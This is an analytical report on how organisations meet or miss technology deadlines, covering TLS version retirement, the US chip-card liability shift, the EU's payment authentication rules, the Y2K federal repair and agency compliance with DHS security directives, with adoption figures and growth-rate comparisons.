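| October 2018 | about 70% | 6% | 0.5% |
| Early 2020 | 61.5% | 3.2% | 0.3% |
| June 2022 | – | 0.09% | – |
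| September 2025 | 23.5% | – | – |
| June 2026 | – | 0.02% | – |

The 2006 figure is from a survey that *Towards Forward Secure Internet Traffic* cites, and the newest version in that survey's results was TLS 1.0. The figures for 2018 to 2020 in the first two columns are from SSL Pulse. Vumetric's *These truly are the end times for TLS 1.0, 1.1* (2020) and Duo's *Browsers will block sites using old versions of TLS in March* reported the early 2020 ones. The 2022 and 2026 figures are from Helme's crawls.

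In early 2020, well over half of popular sites accepted TLS 1.0, but only one in thirty would have stopped working without it. The browsers' deadline put pressure only on that small group. Browsers showed no warning for a site that had added TLS 1.2 and left 1.0 switched on, so its owner had no reason to change a working server.

The rate of change fits this explanation. The share of sites that had turned off TLS 1.0 rose from 12% in March 2018 to 38.5% in early 2020, which implies a logistic growth rate (k) of about 0.8 per year. From then until September 2025, the implied k was only about 0.3, so removal slowed after the browsers' cut-off. The SHA-1 change, in which owners had to replace their old certificates to keep their sites working, had a k of about 3.2.

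Some of the delay may be deliberate, because the busiest sites probably have more visitors with very old devices. TechRadar's *Many of the world's top websites still support older, deprecated security protocols* summarises an analysis by the security company F5, which found that the 100 most visited sites were more likely than much less busy ones to accept the old versions.

Counts of all web servers are harder to interpret. *Old TLS versions* (Kopriva, 2021) used data from the scanning service Shodan and found that 50% accepted TLS 1.0 in March 2021, the same as six months earlier. *Changes in SSL and TLS support in 2024* (Kopriva, 2024) reported a figure of about 22% by the end of 2024. However, only 44% appeared to support TLS 1.2, which nearly every working encrypted site supports, so the scan had probably counted many addresses with no recorded TLS version. The 22% is about half of the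 share that supported TLS 1.2, so there may have been little improvement since 2021.

Kopriva thought the remaining support for early TLS was hardly a serious problem, because most browsers won't use the old versions, but it does suggest that nobody is maintaining the server. Some servers also have to support old machines. A reader of the 2021 article described a client's postal meter that stopped working when a firewall began interfering with TLS 1.0 traffic, and the client had to make an exception for that device.

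Email has no equivalent of the browsers' cut-off. *TLS in the wild* found that in 2015 the mail and chat servers it scanned chose TLS 1.0 in 39% of cases, and that 59% of observed connections used it. Nine years later, Kopriva found that roughly 30% of mail servers still accepted TLS 1.0, about as many as supported TLS 1.3.

### TLS 1.3 spread without a deadline

Nobody required ordinary websites to adopt TLS 1.3. Firefox turned it on by default in May 2018, before the IETF had published the final version, and Chrome supported it by that October. Adding it could make a site's connections faster and carried little risk, because the site could keep TLS 1.2 for visitors with older browsers.

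Chrome first made TLS 1.3 its default in 2017, but some companies' network filters, which sit between browser and server, did not recognise it and broke the connections. Google turned it off again, and the designers changed the protocol so that its opening messages looked like those of TLS 1.2.

A few large companies accounted for most of the early use of TLS 1.3. *The Era of TLS 1.3* (2019) found that Cloudflare owned over 70% of the internet addresses that offered it, while Facebook received the overwhelming majority of the connections that used it. Amazon handled more than a third of connections on older versions but only 0.42% of those on TLS 1.3.

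Among the sites in SSL Pulse, support for TLS 1.3 rose from 25% in early 2020 to 62% in May 2023 and 75% by September 2025. This implies a logistic growth rate (k) of about 0.4 per year, or about eleven years to go from 10% to 90%. That is fast for technological change, but only about an eighth as steep as the SHA-1 switch.

Helme's crawls show the same spread from a different angle:

| Version negotiated | June 2022 | June 2026 |
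|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.3 | 378,162 sites | 576,464 sites |
| TLS 1.2 | 180,121 | 70,395 |
| TLS 1.1 | 0 | 0 |
| TLS 1.0 | 512 | 106 |

TLS 1.3's share of these sites rose from 68% to 89%. Helme concluded that the legacy versions were "essentially gone", but the crawler records only the version negotiated, normally the newest that both it and the server support. The table therefore counts a server that accepts every version from 1.0 to 1.3 only under 1.3. The 106 sites are those that supported nothing newer than TLS 1.0, whereas SSL Pulse's 23.5% covers every site that still accepts it, which would be about 35,000 of its 150,000 sites.

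Governments have been slower than popular sites. *A worldwide overview on the information security posture of online public services* (2023) examined platforms on 3,068 domains and found that fewer than half supported TLS 1.3, while a third still accepted TLS 1.0.

NIST's guidelines of August 2019 required US federal agencies to support TLS 1.3 by 1 January 2024. In January 2025 President Biden ordered new requirements with a deadline of 2 January 2030, and President Trump kept that date when he revised the order in June 2025. Neither order described this as a postponement, but agencies that had missed NIST's date gained up to six more years.

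There is now pressure to retire TLS 1.2 too, because only TLS 1.3 supports post-quantum key exchange. As of July 2026, the IETF had set no date for this. How's My SSL?, a service that tests browsers and other programs that connect to websites, announced in *TLS 1.3, 1.2, and post-quantum ranking changes* (2026) that it would rate TLS 1.2 connections "Improvable" from June 2026 and "Bad" from 14 December.

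## Do liability and fines make companies switch on time?

Financial pressure moved most American shops to chip cards, but mainly after the liability deadline. In October 2015, when card networks made shops without chip terminals liable for counterfeit-card fraud, fewer than one storefront in ten accepted chips. The share reached 80% almost four years later. Fuel stations had their deadline postponed by a total of three and a half years. In Europe, the law required payment firms to check online customers' identity. Nearly all shops were ready within months of the enforced deadline, but regulators had already postponed it by 15 months.

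### Who pays for a cloned card

A magnetic stripe holds the same data at every purchase, so a criminal who copies it can make a working card. A chip creates a new code for each payment, which makes copied data nearly useless at a chip terminal. This protection works only if the bank issues a chip card and the shop buys a chip terminal.

Until 2015 the bank that issued the card absorbed most counterfeit losses in American shops. A shop that bought a new terminal was therefore paying to reduce the bank's losses. Visa (2011) announced that this would change on 1 October 2015, and two years later for fuel pumps. The other networks followed. The new rules assigned the loss from a counterfeit card to whichever side had prevented a chip payment:

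| | Shop has a chip terminal | Shop has no chip terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's card has a chip | Bank pays | Shop pays |
| Customer's card has no chip | Bank pays | Bank pays |

Merchants bear this liability through chargebacks, according to *The Initial Effects of EMV Migration on Chargebacks in the United States* (Hayashi, Markiewicz and Minhas, 2018). When a customer disputes a payment, the issuing bank refunds it and reclaims the sum from the merchant's bank, which takes it from the merchant.

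Each chip card a bank sent out moved some risk from the bank to shops with old terminals. Banks switched before most shops did. In December 2015, chip cards accounted for 72% of spending on Visa credit cards, but only about a sixth of storefronts could read the chips.

Visa also offered shops a reward for switching. From October 2012, a shop with at least 75% of its Visa transactions on suitable chip terminals could skip its annual check against the card industry's security rules. Visa required payment processors to support chips by April 2013, but shops could keep their old terminals if they were willing to bear the fraud losses.

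### How quickly shops switched

The counts below come from Visa's review of 2015 and its updates for September 2016, December 2016, December 2017, December 2018 and June 2019. Visa counted a location if it had completed a chip transaction in the previous 30 days. The first two percentages are estimates based on a total of about 4.6 million storefronts, which is implied by Visa's later figures.

| Date | Locations accepting chips | Share of storefronts |
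|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 392,000 | about 8.5% |
| December 2015 | 766,000 | about 17% |
| September 2016 | 1.64 million | 36% |
| December 2016 | 1.81 million | 39% |
| December 2017 | 2.7 million | 59% |
| December 2018 | 3.1 million | 68% |
| June 2019 | 3.7 million | 80% |

Visa gave four years' notice of its liability shift, but under 9% of US merchant locations accepted chip cards when it took effect in October 2015. About 200,000 more locations began accepting them that month, half as many as in all the years before. Half of locations accepted them by mid-2017, nearly six years after Visa's announcement but less than two years after the shift.

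The logistic growth rate (k) was about 1.8 per year in the first year after the shift and 0.7 over the next three years. Both are well below the 3.2 per year of the SHA-1 replacement.

The pace differs when measured by spending or payments instead of storefronts. The 39% of storefronts that accepted chips in December 2016 handled 49% of Visa's in-store spending. Chips accounted for 57% of in-person card payments in 2018, up from 2% in 2015, according to the Atlanta Fed's *Fuel Pump EMV Chip Liability Shift Looms Large* (2020). Visa also reported that 99% of US payment volume was "on EMV cards" in June 2019, but that includes payments in which a customer swiped a chip card's stripe at an old terminal. The figure reflects how many cards had chips and shows little about how many shops had switched.

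### How fuel stations won more time

Visa had given fuel pumps an extra two years because it expected them to be harder to upgrade. In December 2016, it delayed the liability shift for pumps from October 2017 to 1 October 2020, according to the security news site Krebs on Security. Visa's *U.S. Automated Fuel Dispenser EMV Liability Shift Delayed* attributed the change to problems with the readiness of pump equipment.

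Conexxus (2019), a survey by the fuel retailers' technology-standards group, similarly found that 52% of operators who had not finished upgrading their pumps blamed a lack of available software. None of the seven oil companies and distributors that answered a separate question had certified pump systems from all its suppliers. Large chains had the most trouble because they used many combinations of pump, payment software and terminal, and each combination needed testing.

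Visa still held some stations liable for counterfeit fraud in the meantime. From July 2017 it identified stations where this fraud reached $10,000 in a month and 0.20% of sales. If a station stayed above both thresholds after a few months' warning, banks could charge the fraud back to it. Stations where fraud reached 2% of sales got no warning period.

When the pandemic struck, the industry asked for another delay to the EMV deadline, then set for 1 October 2020. Visa refused on 6 April, saying it was too soon to decide (Convenience Store News, *Visa Denies Request to Delay Oct. 1 EMV Deadline*). By 30 April it had agreed, and it moved its deadline to 17 April 2021 (Visa, 2020). Mastercard chose 16 April 2021 (Mastercard, 2020). *Card Firms Postpone EMV Deadline* (Blom, 2020) credits letters from NACS, the convenience stores' trade association, for the delay.

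Both delays were due to industry-wide obstacles that no single station could remove. Enforcing either date would have penalised most stations for lateness they could partly blame on others. By contrast, the payment firms that won exceptions to the SHA-1 ban had to apply individually and accept conditions. The card networks also kept the October 2015 date for shops, although the card industry's security council postponed its own TLS deadline two months later.

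Many fuel retailers were still not ready when the second delay ended. In a survey by Conexxus (2020), 61% of operators with unfinished upgrades expected to complete them by April 2021, but they owned only 10% of the sites. Operators with more than half of the sites expected to finish in 2023. In April 2021, Linda Toth of Conexxus predicted in NACS's *Avoid Outdoor EMV Chargebacks With Affordable Solutions* that nearly 70% of fuel retailers could be finished by the end of the month. ACI Worldwide's *Less Than Half of Major Fuel Merchants Meet Extended EMV Deadline* (2021) put the share at 48% on the day of the deadline. ACI sells payment software, but Visa similarly estimated that about half of outdoor payments used chips.

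### When it pays to wait

Before a liability shift takes effect, a company that upgrades early pays for the equipment and saves almost nothing. It also risks buying before prices fall or the deadline moves. After the shift, waiting another year is worthwhile if the company expects fraud that year to cost it less than financing the upgrade for a year.

By a rough calculation, the average US fuel station would have been slightly better off paying for card fraud than upgrading its pumps to accept chip cards. Fortune (2020) reported a Conexxus forecast of $451 million in card fraud at fuel retailers that year. The United States had about 153,000 convenience and fuel stores, four-fifths of which sold fuel, so the loss would have averaged about $3,700 per station. American Banker's *Why many gas stations don't want EMV* cited upgrade costs of $6,000 to $10,000 per pump, or $48,000 to $80,000 for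 a station with eight pumps. Financing that at 8% would cost $3,840 to $6,400 a year in interest.

However, waiting costs a station more as others upgrade, because criminals take cloned cards to the stations that still accept them. If the same $451 million fell on only a quarter of stations, each would lose about $14,700 a year, and the upgrade would pay for itself in roughly three to five years. The highest estimate Fortune reported was $201,000 per store over seven years, or almost $29,000 a year.

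Conexxus found few companies that said they had decided to pay for fraud indefinitely. Of the 46 operators without chip-reading pumps in its 2019 survey, only one had ruled them out and eight were undecided. Three of the seven who explained their reluctance said the risk did not justify the expense. In the autumn 2020 survey, nobody ruled out upgrading. The samples were small and self-selected, and they probably missed many independent stations. More than 60% of American convenience and fuel stores belong to someone with a single store, but only 11 of the 79 store operators in the 2019 survey had just one.

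Stations' behavior is stronger evidence that some preferred to pay for fraud rather than upgrade. NACS's *25% of C-Stores Are Not EMV Compliant* (2022) reported that about a quarter of convenience retailers had still not upgraded their pumps a year after the liability shift. An equipment supplier sponsored the article and had a reason to stress that figure, but it is consistent with the cost comparison for stations with little fraud. A fifth of all storefronts still did not accept chips in June 2019, almost four years after the liability shift for stores.

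Some of the evidence that liability works comes from the same fuel retailers. In mid-2019, 86% of operators had chip terminals working in all their shops, where liability had applied since 2015, but only 14% had them at all their pumps, where it had not yet begun. Pumps were also more expensive and lacked certified software, so liability explains only part of the gap. Once the liability shift reached pumps, it quickly affected stations' bills. According to Convenience Store News (2021), the chip rules accounted for almost 60% of chargebacks in May 2021, compared with 5% to 8% before April.

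Liability therefore gives companies with heavy fraud a strong reason to switch, but gives those with little fraud only a weak one. A liability rule for harm done by AI agents might work the same way. To get the last few per cent to switch, an authority has to add another measure, such as a refusal to process the old kind of payment.

### What happened to counterfeit fraud

Visa reported that counterfeit losses fell 87% at fully upgraded merchants and 62% across all merchants between September 2015 and March 2019. Mastercard reported an 88% fall in the fraud rate at upgraded merchants over a similar period.

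Some of that fraud probably moved to merchants that had not switched. In the first year, counterfeit fraud fell 52% at upgraded merchants but only 14% overall. If the upgraded merchants had more than about 27% of the fraud at the start, fraud must have risen at the others. By late 2019, fuel pumps accounted for 17% of the in-person fraud losses that US banks reported to Mastercard.

Data on debit cards are less encouraging. *Did Card-Present Fraud Rates Decline in the United States* (Hayashi, 2025) calculates losses from Federal Reserve surveys of large banks. On networks such as Visa and Mastercard, counterfeit fraud cost 9.0 cents per $100 of in-person debit spending in 2015, 6.6 cents in 2017 and 9.1 cents in 2021. *New Data on Card-Present and Card-Not-Present Fraud Rates* (Hayashi, 2026) puts the 2023 figure at 8.0 cents. Rates in Australia and France were around 0.1 cents in 2021.

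These results need not contradict Visa's, which also cover credit cards and stop in 2019. Hayashi suggests that criminals may have got around the chip by copying stripe data at fuel pumps and cash machines and putting it on cards whose chips they had deliberately damaged. When a chip fails, a terminal may read the stripe instead. Banks generally bear the loss from fraud in that case, so shops with chip terminals have little financial reason to refuse the card.

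The shift did achieve its narrower aim of moving costs. By 2021 merchants were losing 7.9 cents per $100 to in-person debit fraud on these networks, while the banks were losing 4.3 cents.

### Europe's rule for online payments

The European Union instead imposed a legal duty on banks and payment firms. Its revised payment services law requires them to use strong customer authentication, meaning two independent proofs of identity, such as a password and a code sent to the customer's phone. National regulators can punish those that don't comply. The law affects shops indirectly, because the customer's bank should refuse a payment that arrives without the proofs unless an exemption applies.

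The rule applied from 14 September 2019. That June, the European Banking Authority (EBA), which coordinates national regulators, had let them give firms limited extra time for online card payments. In October, EBA (2019) set a deadline of 31 December 2020. FinTech Futures' *EBA sets December 2020 migration deadline for SCA compliance* explained that the extra time suspended sanctions but did not delay the law. In return, regulators had to supervise the change. Banco de España, Spain's central bank, for example, collected migration plans from payment firms and tracked their progress, according to its *Supervision Report 2021*.

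Britain took longer. Its regulator had wanted a longer extension than the EBA allowed, and began full enforcement only in March 2022, 30 months after the original date. The Payments Association (2021) was still studying British firms' readiness and remaining obstacles three months before enforcement began.

Several months into enforcement, Financial Institutions News' *EBA reports on industry readiness for SCA* (2021) published EBA figures showing that, in the EU, 99% of merchants could support the new checks and 94% of cards were ready for them, but only 82% of customers had enrolled. Issuing banks reported that 87% of online card payments met the requirements. The EBA's *Report on the data provided by payment service providers on their readiness* warned that some firms had interpreted the reporting rules differently and that cross-border payments could lower a country's figures.

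Merchant readiness in Europe was far higher than in the American chip migration, partly because online shops had no terminals to replace and could often rely on a payment supplier's software update.

EuroCommerce's *Retail Joint Letter on measuring the impact of SCA* (2021) complained that technical delays and confusion at checkout during the switch led customers to abandon purchases. It also objected that banks in several countries were insisting on the extra check when the rules did not require it. A shop's payment firm can ask to skip the check when its analysis shows a low risk of fraud, but the customer's bank can refuse. Refusing protects the bank from a possible fraud loss, while the shop bears most of the cost if the customer gives up.

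The number of fraudulent online card payments fell by about 50% at issuing banks, and by 40% at the firms that process payments for shops, between December 2020 and April 2021, as enforcement began (EBA, 2022). Some of the drop may be seasonal, since December is a busy shopping month. The EBA also found that the share of remote card payments that were fraudulent was five times as high without strong authentication as with it. The two groups contain different kinds of payment, so this ratio does not isolate the effect of authentication.

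## Why was the Year 2000 repair finished on time?

In December 1999, US federal agencies reported that 99.9% of their most important computer systems were ready for the year 2000, up from 21% in May 1997. Nobody could postpone 1 January 2000, so agencies had no reason to hope for an extension. The government also set them an earlier deadline, published their progress and gave them extra money. However, agencies cut more than a quarter of the systems from their lists during the repair, which makes progress midway through look faster than it was.

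### Two-digit years

Many older programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they would have read "00" as 1900. A program that calculated the age of someone born in 1930 would have gone from 99 − 30 = 69 to 00 − 30 = −30. Nextgov's *President's Y2K council disbands* (2000) explained that errors like this could corrupt data or crash the system.

Programmers had to find the dates before they could fix them. In *Year 2000 Computing Crisis*, Willemssen (1999) of the General Accounting Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, told lawmakers that many federal systems were 20 to 25 years old, poorly documented and written in obsolete languages. Some contained millions of lines of code, and agencies had to check every line.

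The thorough repair was to store all four digits of the year. A quicker one, called windowing, kept two digits and used a pivot, such as 50. The program then read 00 to 49 as the 2000s and 50 to 99 as the 1900s. A windowed program fails again when the year reaches its pivot.

The Year 2000 repair concerned reliability, not security. An organisation that did nothing could expect its own systems to fail on a known day, whereas the owner of a web server that still accepts TLS 1.0 may never notice any harm. The repair is still a useful comparison because it is the best-measured case of a deadline that no authority could move.

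### From 21% to 99.9%

The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agencies' spending, collected quarterly reports from the 24 largest agencies. The agencies counted their "mission-critical" systems, those they judged essential to their work. The table combines OMB's reports with figures from Willemssen and from press coverage at the time. The fourth column shows ready systems as a share of the 8,589 on the list in November 1997, when it was longest.

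| Date | Systems on the list | Reported ready | Ready, as a share of the longest list | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 1997 | 7,649 | 21% | 19% | $2.8 billion |
| August 1997 | 8,562 | 19% | 19% | $3.8 billion |
| November 1997 | 8,589 | 27% | 27% | $3.9 billion |
| February 1998 | 7,850 | 35% | 32% | $4.7 billion |
| May 1998 | 7,336 | 40% | 34% | $5.0 billion |
| August 1998 | 7,343 | 50% | 43% | $5.4 billion |
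| November 1998 | 6,696 | 61% | 48% | $6.4 billion |
| February 1999 | 6,399 | 79% | 59% | $6.8 billion |
| 31 March 1999 | – | 92% | – | – |
| May 1999 | 6,190 | 93% | 67% | $8.05 billion |
| December 1999 | 6,175 | 99.9% | 72% | $8.38 billion |

According to CBS News, just over half of the 3,692 systems counted as ready in August 1998 had never had the fault. So although about half of all agency systems were counted as ready, agencies had fixed or replaced only about a quarter.

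The pace increased as the date approached. The logistic growth rate (k) was about 1.5 per year from November 1997 to November 1998, and about 5 from then until the internal deadline of 31 March 1999. Part of that rise came from the shrinking list of systems, but the list hardly changed between May and December 1999, when k was nearly 7. That last rate is about twice that of the SHA-1 replacement, which seems to have left a longer tail. OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1999) listed only eight unfinished systems in December, six at the Defense Department and two at the Justice Department, and most of them did administrative work.

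This late burst misled at least one forecaster. Government Executive (1998) reported that in November Representative Steve Horn, who chaired the House subcommittee overseeing the repair, estimated that nearly a third of systems would miss the March deadline at the current rate of progress. Only 8% missed it, or about 15% measured against the longer list of systems in use when Horn made his forecast. In August 1998, OMB's *Progress on Year 2000 Conversion* (1998) had noted that many agencies planned to complete a large number of systems in the last month. This troubled OMB because computer projects often run late, but most of the agencies' plans worked.

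### Why the list shrank

The list of mission-critical federal systems shrank by 2,414, or 28%, between November 1997 and December 1999. OMB (1997) had let agencies decide which systems were mission-critical, on the grounds that they knew their own systems best. When the list shrank by more than 700 systems in one quarter, OMB (1998) said this was because senior managers had "refined their lists". The Energy Department, for example, decided that over 80 of its 468 systems were not truly critical. The Agriculture Department made the largest cut for which figures are available, from 1,341 systems to 349 by May 1999, which was about two-fifths of the total reduction up to then.

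Some systems probably left the list because agencies shut them down. They had planned to retire 381 in November 1997. But agencies seem to have made most of the cuts by reclassifying systems. Government Executive's *OMB cracks down on Y2K slowpokes* (1998) calculated that agencies had dropped 1,253 systems in six months, while the number ready had risen by 617. The reported share of ready systems rose from 27% to 40% in that time. It would have reached about 34% if the list had stayed the same length.

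That 34% is a minimum, because some of the dropped systems may already have been ready. At the Department of Health and Human Services, cutting the list lowered the percentage of systems that were ready. Agencies also repaired many systems that were less important, and by December 1999 they reported over 97% of these finished. The shorter list therefore inflated the percentages for 1998 and early 1999 far more than the final one.

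Agencies short of time had good reason to decide which systems mattered most, but those falling behind could also use these decisions to improve their published figures. The reports don't show which motive was stronger. A safety rule that let AI companies decide which of their systems it covered would create the same problem.

### How the government managed the repair

OMB originally gave agencies until November 1999. In the winter of 1997–98 it moved the deadline eight months earlier, to March 1999, to leave room for delays and give agencies time to run the repaired systems in daily use and test data exchanges with states and companies. Agencies that expected to miss the new deadline had to explain what they would do if the system failed. In the SHA-1, TLS and payment-card cases, by contrast, most deadline changes gave people more time.

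OMB also publicly sorted the agencies into three groups. Those in the lowest group had shown too little evidence of progress, and from mid-1998 they had to report monthly. John Koskinen, who chaired a presidential council created in February 1998 to coordinate the repair, attended these agencies' monthly senior management meetings. In September 1998 Vice President Gore met their leaders.

Horn's subcommittee also gave agencies letter grades, which the Energy Department later said got senior managers' attention. Daryl White, the Interior Department's chief information officer, objected that the grades rewarded only completed systems. *As SBA finishes date code work, OMB lauds federal 2000 progress* (Route Fifty, 1998) reports his argument that an agency that had finished two of 100 systems and started none of the others would score higher than one that had done 90% of the work on 90 systems.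 Interior's own grade rose from D to B in one quarter when it completed a large batch of systems.

Agencies that lagged could lose money for other computer projects. The Agriculture Department required special approval for computer purchases over $25,000, and the Energy Department withheld funds from a programme that could not certify adequate progress. Congress provided $3.35 billion in emergency funding. Agencies could also rehire retired programmers without the usual pay cut.

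Agencies reported their own progress, so OMB pressed them to have outsiders check the repairs. The checks found serious errors. The agency that ran Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, relied on contractors' systems to process claims. Willemssen testified that it had reported 54 of these systems as ready at the end of 1998, but independent reviewers found that none was. Government Executive's *Year 2000 Fix on Schedule* (1997) noted that in the spring of 1997 no agency had reported being behind schedule. By August, OMB had placed four in its lowest group.

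Agencies also prepared for failures. They wrote plans to continue essential work by other means and separate plans for the first days of January. The presidential council monitored events around the clock from 30 December to 3 January.

The effect of this management is hard to separate from that of the date. GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000) credited leadership, oversight and partnerships with states and companies, but much of its evidence came from officials who had taken part. State governments offer a rough comparison, since they faced the same date without OMB's control over their budgets. In early April 1999, when federal agencies had just reported 92% of systems ready, only 17 of the 48 states and territories that gave figures had done more than 75% of the work of returning repaired systems to use. By mid-June, 30 had done at least 75%, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing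 Challenge* (1999). The measures differ, but they suggest that federal pressure brought completion forward by some months and that the states then hurried because of the date itself.

### What it cost

The federal cost estimate tripled in two and a half years, even as the list of critical systems shrank. Many agencies had made their first estimates before they had finished examining their systems. Independent checks then found repairs that needed redoing, and some agencies paid to fix old systems in case the replacements were late. OMB reported that in the spring of 1999 the estimate rose by $1.3 billion in one quarter, including $1.05 billion for the Defense Department.

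The final figure was about $8.4 billion, excluding replacements that agencies would have made anyway and the federal share of the cost of repairing state systems. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), by the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, uses a rounded figure of $8.5 billion.

The national figure is much less certain. The Commerce Department estimated that American government and business together spent about $100 billion. Among research firms, International Data Corporation estimated $134 billion and Gartner $150 billion to $225 billion. Estimators had no agreed method, and many organisations assumed a cost of one dollar per line of code. Part of the money paid for new computers that companies would have bought a little later.

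### Who was less prepared

Local governments started later than federal agencies. In a November 1998 survey of 500 counties, half had a countywide plan and only 16% had repaired or replaced their systems. A survey of 220 cities, published two months later, found that 22% had repaired less than half of theirs. By December 1999, 41 of 55 states and territories had finished work on all ten of the main federal programmes they ran, such as food stamps and unemployment insurance.

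Preparation also varied among private companies. American electricity companies reported in November 1998 that they had done, on average, 44% of their repairs and testing, and almost half did not expect to meet the industry's June 1999 target. In January 1999 the presidential council found that large organisations were generally better prepared than small ones. Some small firms thought the problem would not affect them or planned to wait until something broke.

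After the new year, 872 hospitals, doctors and other senders submitted at least 50,475 Medicare claims dated 1900 or 2099. Most came from providers that had not upgraded their systems. Medicare's contractors returned the claims.

Most other countries began even later. About 120 sent delegates to the first United Nations meeting on the problem in December 1998, "probably half of whom weren't sure why they were there", as Koskinen put it. More than 170 countries took part in the second meeting, in June 1999, and nearly all of them had begun a serious national effort by then.

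### Was the spending necessary?

Little went wrong anywhere. In the United States, a ground station that processed data from spy satellites failed and did not fully recover until 3 January. A system that warns of dangerous winds stopped for about two hours at eight sites, and some credit card companies billed customers twice. Countries that had spent much less, including some that American officials had expected to suffer badly, also had few problems. Much of the American spending may therefore have been wasted.

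The Senate committee admitted that the calm abroad was "somewhat surprising" but concluded that the spending had been justified. It offered several explanations:

- Late starters did more repairs in the last two months of 1999 than outsiders realised, using tools and experience that earlier starters had already paid for.
- Many countries simply set their computers' clocks back, which postponed the fault instead of removing it.
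- Multinational companies repaired their foreign offices and pushed local suppliers to prepare.
- Some power companies and other services switched to manual operation or had extra staff ready.

The committee also noted that the United States was more computerised than countries such as Italy, Spain and Russia, so it had more to repair. But it conceded that little was known about how automated other countries' power and telephone networks were, so it is hard to tell whether those countries repaired their systems cheaply or had few systems at risk.

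The first explanation partly supports the critics, because it implies that starting later was cheaper. But someone had to develop the tools first. Fixing systems only after they failed might also have worked for a single organisation, but OMB warned in 1998 that help would be scarce in January 2000 if many systems failed at once.

The critics' strongest example is embedded chips, the small processors inside equipment such as lifts and medical devices. In late 1998 and early 1999, experts expected 2% to 3% of them to fail. Tests in the last quarter of 1999 put the figure at 0.001%. Much of the work on chips therefore turned out to be unnecessary, although nobody could know that before the tests.

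The case for repairing large government systems is stronger. OMB reported in February 1999 that 4,130 of the 6,399 critical federal systems had needed repair or still did. The misdated Medicare claims suggest that not every fault would have caused serious harm. But providers sent those claims to a repaired system that could reject them, and the result might have been worse if Medicare's own systems had failed too.

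The Senate committee had spent almost two years urging organisations to prepare, so it was not a neutral judge of whether they had needed to. The record of failures is also incomplete, because companies and governments had little reason to admit them. On the official international website, 32 countries, including Britain and Germany, reported no incidents, even though reliable news services had reported incidents in those countries. The committee had no comparison of similar organisations that did and did not make repairs, which would have been a better test.

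## How well do US agencies meet security orders?

US agencies often miss the deadlines in security orders, but how badly depends on what the order asks for. In October 2017 the government gave them a year to make mail systems reject forged email from their domains. Between 57% and 74% of domains met the deadline, depending on who counted, and 92% complied within another seven months. An earlier order had given agencies two years to make their public servers work with IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses. Only 16% of domains met that deadline.

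These orders are worth comparing because they went to the same organisations, with much the same budgets and managers. Most came from the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) or from OMB, which also ran the Year 2000 reporting. A 2014 law let DHS issue binding directives to civilian agencies, and DHS issued eight between May 2015 and April 2019. The directives do not cover national security systems or certain Defense Department and intelligence agency systems.

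| Order | Time allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IPv6 on public servers (2010) | two years | 16% of domains at the deadline |
| Fix critical flaws in internet-facing systems (2015) | 30 days per flaw | 58% to 87% on time, depending on the year |
| HTTPS-only websites (2015) | about 19 months | 90% of web hosts more than two years after the deadline |
| Repair vulnerable network devices (2016) | 45 days | about half after six months |
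| Reject forged email (2017) | one year | 57% to 74% of domains at the deadline |
| Fix serious weaknesses in the most valuable systems (2018) | 30 days per weakness | 18% on time |
| 80% of devices on IPv6 only (2020) | almost five years | no agency had announced success |
| Multi-factor login (2021) | 180 days | 85% of systems in the following fiscal year |
| Highest level of event logging (2021) | two years | 3 of 23 agencies |

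The percentages count different things, such as domains, flaws or agencies, so they are only roughly comparable.

### Rejecting forged email

Anyone can send an email with a government address in the "From" line. SPF and DKIM help receivers spot the forgery. With SPF, a domain's owner publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. DKIM adds a digital signature to each message. DMARC, a newer method, lets the owner tell receivers how to treat messages that pass neither check. The owner can choose "none" (no instruction), "quarantine" (put the message in the junk folder) or "reject" (refuse it), and can ask receivers for reports on what they saw.

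DHS's *BOD 18-01*, issued on 16 October 2017, required every agency domain to have a DMARC record by 15 January 2018 and a DMARC policy of "reject" by 16 October 2018. Agencies had to submit a plan within 30 days and then report monthly, while DHS scanned their domains from outside.

The second step is much harder than the first. Patrick Peterson, chairman of the email security company Agari, said in eWEEK's *US Government Enforces DMARC Email Security Reject Policies* (2018) that publishing a DMARC record set to "none" takes five minutes. Moving to "reject" is risky because most large organisations use dozens of outside services to send mail. If an agency forgets to authorise one of them, receivers will refuse the genuine messages sent through that service.

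Three companies that sold DMARC services tracked whether agencies met the deadline, and their results differed by 17 percentage points. The table combines figures from Agari's *Responding to BOD 18-01, agencies rally to complete the fastest sector-wide adoption* (2018), Valimail's *Federal compliance with email authentication directive continues to grow* (2018) and Proofpoint. The Proofpoint figures come from Kerner's *DMARC Email Security Adoption Soars as US Government Deadline Hits* (2018) and SecurityWeek's *Many Federal Agencies Fail to Meet DMARC Implementation Deadline* (2018). The last row comes from DHS's own scans, reported in GAO's *DHS Directives Have Strengthened Federal Cybersecurity, but Improvements Are Needed* (2020).

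| Source of count | Date | Domains | Any DMARC record | Rejecting forgeries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agari | 15 October 2018 | 1,144 | 85% | 74% |
| Proofpoint | 11 October 2018 | 1,311 | – | 62% |
| Valimail | 17 October 2018 | 1,315 | 75% | 57% |
| DHS scans | 13 May 2019 | – | 99% | 92% |

Much of the disagreement comes from Valimail's longer list of domains. Agari found 977 domains with a record and Valimail found 988, so the longer list accounts for almost all of the gap between 85% and 75%. It doesn't explain the whole gap in rejection, because Agari counted 851 rejecting domains and 57% of Valimail's list is only about 750. Valimail may have excluded faulty records that Agari accepted. In January, Valimail had found 698 domains with a record but considered only 589 of the records valid.

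Agari's list also included 65 domains of the Defense Department and intelligence bodies, which the directive largely exempted. None of them rejected forgeries, and excluding them raises Agari's figure from 74% to 79%.

The companies' commercial interest could have biased their figures in either direction, since a low figure suggests that agencies still need help and a high one that the product works. DHS's later figure of 92% gives no sign that the companies exaggerated the progress. However, GAO left out agencies with missing scan data, which may have raised the official figure slightly.

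All these figures probably overstate how much government mail was protected, because many government domains never send mail, and an agency can set those to "reject" without risk. SecurityWeek reported that 63% of the domains Valimail counted as compliant just before the deadline did not send email. Agari found that 250 of the 278 domains with no policy or only "none" did send email. If Valimail's proportion also held for Agari's 851 rejecting domains, about 315 of those sent mail. By this rough estimate, only 56% of the domains that sent mail had switched to "reject" by the deadline, compared with 95% of those that did not.

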